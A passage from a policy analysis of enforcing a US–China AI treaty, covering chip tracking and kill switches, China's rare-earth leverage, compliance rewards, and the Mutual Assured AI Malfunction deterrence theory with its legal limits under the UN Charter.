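China has already reacted to the possibility that American chips contain such controls. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require location tracking in exported chips. On 31 July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

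Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" through which anyone could control them remotely. Days later its head of security wrote that building a kill switch into a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained either function. It may have had other motives, since Washington had just allowed H20 sales to resume and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

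The episode suggests that China would refuse chips whose controls came from Washington alone, which would give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. It does not prove that China would reject controls it had agreed to. To win China's consent, both countries would probably have to design the lock together, let each other's engineers take it apart, and put it in American chips as well. The Pentagon would object to a Chinese signature on its chips as much as Beijing objected to the H20.

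### Rare earths and the truce

China can also withhold supplies. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and 36 percent of its mined antimony in 2025.

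In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for rare earths. Within weeks this left some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan without magnets, and they had to stop production. In May China and the United States cut most of the tariffs they had just put on each other.

China went further that October and claimed control over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made abroad using American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, the United States cut a tariff and suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

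China used its minerals to get an American export control suspended. If an AI agreement used the same kind of control as a penalty, Washington would have to expect the same response and might have to accept factory closures at home to keep the penalty in place. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) reports that fear of another rare-earth ban has been one argument against tougher chip controls.

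Both governments have lately been careful. After the rule of 16 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that it had already extended the pause on the wider rare-earth controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the trade truce expires on 10 January, and quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, who points out that China still requires general export licences and still bans sales to the US military.

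Withholding minerals, China's penalty, can hurt sooner than withholding chips, America's, because a factory stops when it runs out of magnets, while a data centre keeps working when it can't buy new chips. The effect of withholding minerals should fade as other countries open mines and refineries, though this will be slow. Mint cites research on the 2018–19 tariffs which found that affected American companies took an average of three years to find a new Asian supplier.

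### Who could penalise the United States

A small economic penalty, backed by a legal ruling and a set date, has changed American policy before. In December 2003 President Bush removed tariffs on steel after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion worth of American goods. The EU had chosen products from politically important states, including oranges from Florida.

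Allies have been more cautious recently. In 2025 the EU and Japan accepted higher American tariffs without retaliating, partly because they rely on the United States for defence. An AI dispute would be harder for them. American companies supply roughly 70 percent of Europe's cloud computing, so a European government that shut out American AI would disrupt its own businesses and public services first. The states that make chips and chipmaking tools could do serious damage by withholding them, but they too depend on American protection.

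That leaves China as the only state that has recently put enough economic pressure on Washington to win concessions. Restricting its mineral exports could make an American violation more expensive, but could not stop a training run on chips already in Texas. A treaty could partly make up for this by setting the response to an American breach in advance, such as tariffs that every member would apply. Allies that imposed the tariffs would then be keeping a promise rather than choosing to side with Beijing. But few allies are likely to agree to such tariffs unless Washington asks them to.

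### What is left to threaten

China can't lose what it doesn't have. The threat to withhold chips is worth only

V(chips if China complies) − V(chips if China cheats)

where V is the value that Beijing places on each level of supply. Suppose that it values unlimited access to the best American chips at 10, access to H200s at 4 and no access at 0. If China can buy only H200s in any case, cutting them off costs it 4. If it can buy nothing, there is no threat left. But if an agreement offered it the best chips for as long as it complied, the threat would be worth 10. On this argument, existing controls are useful because Washington could lift them as a reward, and then threaten to bring them back.

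Beijing would have to want the reward. It has turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s, presumably to support its own chipmakers, which suggests that older chips would be a weak incentive. It might accept newer ones, or it might have decided that any dependence on American chips is too risky. Huang and his allies argue for selling chips to China because sales would weaken its incentive to make its own. Dependence would also make a later cut-off more painful, as both Beijing and Washington can see.

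American politics is another obstacle. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". China could also doubt that a reward would last. Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, then approved the H200 in December and restricted rented chips the following November. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. A promise to supply chips in return for compliance would need firmer rules than these, preferably an act of Congress.

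Any advanced chips offered to China would also have to come out of a limited supply. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia 44 to 62 billion dollars in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia expects no loss in total revenue, because it has a backlog of other customers. While demand exceeds supply, Washington can refuse China chips at little financial cost, but every advanced chip it offers China is one that an American company wanted.

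Renting chips to China would suit an agreement better than selling them. A sale puts the hardware beyond American control, while the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access within hours and can let inspectors watch the site. The November rule closes off this option, but Washington decides licences under it case by case, so it could allow rentals to Chinese companies that comply with a cap. China would have to trust a foreign host with its data, and might insist that the data centre be in a neutral country.

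### Rewards and what they spread

A reward for joining an AI agreement helps enforce the agreement's rules only if the giver can take the reward back. The reward also should not supply the capability that the rules are meant to limit. Possible rewards differ greatly in both respects.

| Reward | Can the giver withdraw it? | What it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to existing models | Within minutes | Answers that a developer could use to train a rival model |
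| Rented computing power at a monitored site | Within hours | Experience in training models |
| Chips with expiring licences | When the licences run out | Computing power, if the owner breaks the lock |
| Ordinary chips | No | Computing power |
| A model's parameters | No | Everything the model can do |
| Safety research | No | Methods that may also make models more capable |
| Money and training for poorer states | Future payments only | Skills |

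Nuclear history shows how a reward can go wrong. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The NPT nevertheless promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, because without that help many of them would have had little reason to give up weapons.

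Shared research could be the most attractive offer to China. Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals for an international laboratory that alone could train models above a threshold. One proposal, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Chinese and American scientists would work on the strongest models together, and neither country would have to watch the other build them. But the laboratory would develop the systems that the agreement forbids elsewhere, and its scientists could take home what they learned if the agreement collapsed. Joint work on testing and on detecting violations would carry less risk and could begin without a cap on training.

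Poorer states would give up little by joining and would mostly want cheaper rewards. Their governments might value reliable access to existing models for medicine, farming and schools more than a chance to buy chips they could not afford to run. If the United States and China funded this access together, other countries would have less reason to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica.

The Montreal Protocol's fund could pay factories to replace a banned chemical with another that did the same job. An AI agreement has no such substitute to offer a developer who wants to build a more capable model. It could pay for wider use of existing models, which would satisfy a government that wants better hospitals but not one that wants to overtake the United States.

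## Sabotage and military force

A tariff or chip embargo would not stop a developer that already had the chips for a training run. A government that believed a rival's project threatened its survival might try to disable the project with a cyberattack, covert sabotage or an air strike. Some strategists expect such attacks with or without a treaty, and think that fear of them could hold back AI development. The risk depends largely on the target, since a small state might be unable to retaliate, while a strike on China or the United States might start a nuclear war.

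### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would sabotage the project before it was finished, and the threat of sabotage should deter any state from starting one. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

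MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it afterwards. But MAIM relies on attacking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should make the threat clearer and more reliable, for example by agreeing on which activities would provoke sabotage. Both depend on the attacker being able to see the project, tell when it has become dangerous enough to attack, stop it in time, and expect limited retaliation.

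There is little sign that the threat deters anyone yet. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, the step they consider most dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. A defender of MAIM could answer that no project has come close enough to superintelligence to test the theory.

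Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Delaney argue that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, so neither may ever gain a decisive advantage that would be worth going to war to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems did the research without human help.

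Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a problem with the incentives in 2025. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In a simple model, racing pays if

s × V > c

where s is the chance that the project escapes sabotage, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the project. If V is 100 and c is 5, any chance of escape above 5 percent is enough. To deter such a state, attackers would have to be almost certain of success, or threaten damage well beyond the project, which would make war more likely.

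Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence, but they claim only that MAIM would slow a race.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

Satellites can find large data centres, but the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that hardware is an unreliable guide to progress. New algorithms also matter and are much harder to observe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less hardware than American companies.

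A government could easily miss a breakthrough, or see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Better spying would reduce both risks, but the target could not tell whether a spy wanted to check on its progress or steal its methods. Arnold also expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate than American ones, so the United States would have to decide with worse information.

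Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call intelligence recursion, at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney raises a different difficulty, that a government could automate research gradually, leaving its rival no obvious moment to attack.

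Vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly where the limit lies. But a national blackout is unmistakable, whereas even a company's own staff might disagree about how much of its research its AI systems do.

A treaty could have the advantage over MAIM of a clearer threshold, such as the discovery of undeclared chips. But a clear threshold can still be far too low to justify a war. Training on undeclared chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit without producing anything close to superintelligence.

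MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, though it credits Hendrycks and his co-authors with recognising that states will not accept unrestricted AI development.

### Stopping the project in time

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are currently vulnerable. Their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and their hardware comes through fragile supply chains. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort and make a project less competitive. Mazarr counters that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

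Both could be right, because one training run may depend on a few buildings while a country's capacity to train models is spread over many more. An attacker might interrupt one run but fail to prevent the next.

Dispersal would also rule out milder options, such as cyberattacks and covert sabotage, before it ruled out missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist those milder options, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the balance would become dangerously unstable. If developers could train a model across many ordinary buildings, even missiles might not stop them.

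Bombing a data centre after a model has been trained destroys the chips but not necessarily the model, since copies may survive elsewhere. Barnett points out that even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. The attacker would then have no reliable way to know whether it had succeeded, and the target could do nothing to convince the attacker to stop.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

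No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent.

| Attack | Immediate effect | Delay | How the target responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed an unfinished reactor | Iraq never completed the reactor | Began a secret weapons programme |
| Israeli air strike on Syria, 2007 | Destroyed an unfinished reactor | Syria never rebuilt it | Cleared the site and did not strike back |
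| Stuxnet malware in Iran, about 2009–10 | Broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates from a few months to two years | Replaced the machines and added more |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Early American estimates from a few months to two years | Fired missiles and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The Iraqi case shows why destroying a building is a poor measure of a raid's success. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started one because of it. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

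Syria's reactor, by contrast, was a single building that the country could not easily replace without foreign help. An AI project in a small state that depended on imported chips might be similar.

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, killed nobody and did not start a war. Its effect was temporary because Iran could make more centrifuges. Iranian hackers later attacked American banks, and some US officials saw the attacks as retaliation.

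In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for nine days before the United States joined. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and then, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. By the ceasefire on 24 June, more than 1,000 people had died in Iran, according to its government, and about 30 in Israel. In a leaked assessment, American intelligence estimated that the nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

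The strikes also reduced what outsiders knew about where Iran kept its enriched uranium, and a trained model would be far easier to hide. Force did not settle the question of compliance either, since the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council more than a year later.

Something similar happened in Iraq in 1998, a case that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their draft. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the attack and could not return for almost four years.

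A short delay might matter more in AI than it did in these cases. The American lead over China is only about six to eight months, so an attack that stopped a leading project for that long could change which country was ahead. Such an attack would set China back for longer than the United States, because China would struggle to replace advanced chips.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a government or another actor is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try. These actions range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military strikes. The target can be a party, a state that never joined or a state that has left. The party that acts decides for itself whether the evidence is credible.

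Force is meant to be a last resort, and the party should first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But it can skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short. A large data centre can finish a banned training run within days, so an attacker could almost always claim that time was short.

Any action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker should limit harm to civilians where practical and may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. As soon as security permits, it must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or if the attacker decides the threat is over. None of these conditions deals directly with hidden copies of a finished model.

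Other parties promise not to treat a justified action as aggression or answer it with sanctions or reprisals. This protects the attacker only from states that have joined and agree the action was justified. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards but decides by consensus, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could block any finding against itself. China could still insist that the attack had broken the rules and that it was free to respond.

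The draft also makes it hard to leave the agreement. A party must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, the other parties may still attack it. By joining, a country would in effect give up advanced AI for good, which many governments would refuse to do.

Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence, and that written conditions would help prevent abuse. The conditions would give other governments a standard for judging an attack. But another part of the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Together, these provisions could let a party bomb a site over a training run smaller than many that companies have already completed.

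### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence would threaten every country so quickly that states might have to act in advance. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. This view largely dates from the 1840s, when the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming". Training a model is not an armed attack, and it would be hard to show that one was about to follow. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state facing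 a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council.

Israel made a similar argument about self-defence to justify its 1981 raid on Iraq. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected the argument and strongly condemned the raid, but did not impose sanctions on Israel. After the strikes of June 2025, the United States could veto any resolution against itself or Israel. An unlawful attack may therefore bring few formal penalties if the attacker has a veto or a powerful ally.

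Article XII could more easily change how the treaty's parties react to an attack than make the attack legal. A party has arguably consented in advance to force on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether a later government could withdraw that consent. A state that never joined has given no such consent. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter also override any conflicting treaty.

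The law on sabotage by computer is less clear. In 2013 a group of international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre agreed that Stuxnet had been a use of force, because it destroyed equipment, but did not agree on whether it was an armed attack. Interrupting a training run without damaging anything might not count as force, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. The threats behind MAIM could also be unlawful, because the International Court of Justice has advised that threatening to use force is unlawful whenever using it would be.

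### A small state, China and the United States

Suppose that a government considers losing the AI race as bad as a major war. Let p be the chance that a suspicious site contains a project that will succeed, e the chance that an attack stops it, and w the chance that the attack starts such a war. An attack makes sense to that government only if

p × e > w

In the earlier example of an unexplained building, the chance of a violation was 27 percent after an alarm and 62 percent after the host refused an inspection. If every violation would lead to superintelligence, which is far too pessimistic, and an attack worked half the time, the government would accept a risk of war of up to 13 percent after the alarm and 31 percent after the refusal. A leader who put the risk of war at 20 percent would therefore attack only after the refusal, even though more than a third of hosts who refused would be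 innocent.

**A small state.** The risk of war is lowest when the target can't hit back. If a Gulf state sheltered a banned project, the United States and China could probably destroy it, and both might want to. They could also ask the Security Council to authorise force, which would make an attack lawful. This would require at least nine votes in favour and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. But an attack would rarely be necessary, since a small state usually depends on others for its chips. Some small states can also hit back. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor, but it feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul.

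**China.** The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. American officials studied the idea in 1963 and 1964, including joint action with the Soviet Union, but President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck Chinese nuclear sites. China put its forces on alert and moved leaders out of Beijing, and the two sides opened talks. China had only a few nuclear weapons then, compared with about 600 now. A war with China could also spread to Taiwan and cut off the chip supplies on which the American and Chinese AI industries depend.

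**The United States.** MAIM's authors are American, but their theory implies that the United States is the most likely target, because it is ahead. Delaney examines this case and gives his own rough probabilities. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

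0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

The same figures give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, but it is a very high risk for something meant to keep the peace. Delaney adds that Russia might have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of catching up.

China would probably start with covert sabotage, which it could deny. Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But a company whose training run fails may blame a software fault and start again, unaware that it was being warned. An accident could also be mistaken for an attack, as the break-in at Hugging Face might have been if the victim had been a Chinese laboratory.

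### Whether fear could replace enforcement

Katzke and Futerman suggest that the danger of conflict might be enough to enforce restraint once leaders understand it. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence more as a route to an agreement. They think states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage would give them one. They argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since frightened governments would consider attacking even if no one had proposed MAIM.

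Mazarr thinks adopting the theory would make matters worse. Each side would search the other's AI work for signs of danger and might start a war over a misunderstanding, in what he and his colleagues called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could happen even if neither side wanted to dominate. A government that expected its rival to attack would have a reason to attack first, and its rival would know that.

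Mazarr also doubts that any country will pull decisively ahead at a single moment. He expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, and new discoveries to take years to become military advantages. If he is right, governments will seldom face a choice between attacking now and losing forever. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both protect and disperse their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise argues that the United States should deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient, without slowing its progress.

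Resilience would make a first strike less tempting, but it could make a training cap harder to verify, because hidden and scattered data centres are also harder to inspect. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might instead put data centres in remote places and deliberately use weaker cybersecurity than they could, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without killing many people. The weaker cybersecurity would also make it easier for rivals to steal the models.

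Fear of war could give the American and Chinese governments a reason to keep an agreement, and so replace some formal penalties. It can't replace inspections, because a frightened government is most likely to bomb a suspicious building when it has no way to check it. The two governments could promise not to attack each other's declared sites as long as inspectors had access to them. Each would then have a reason to let the inspectors in, and neither would have to accept Article XII's permission to strike first.
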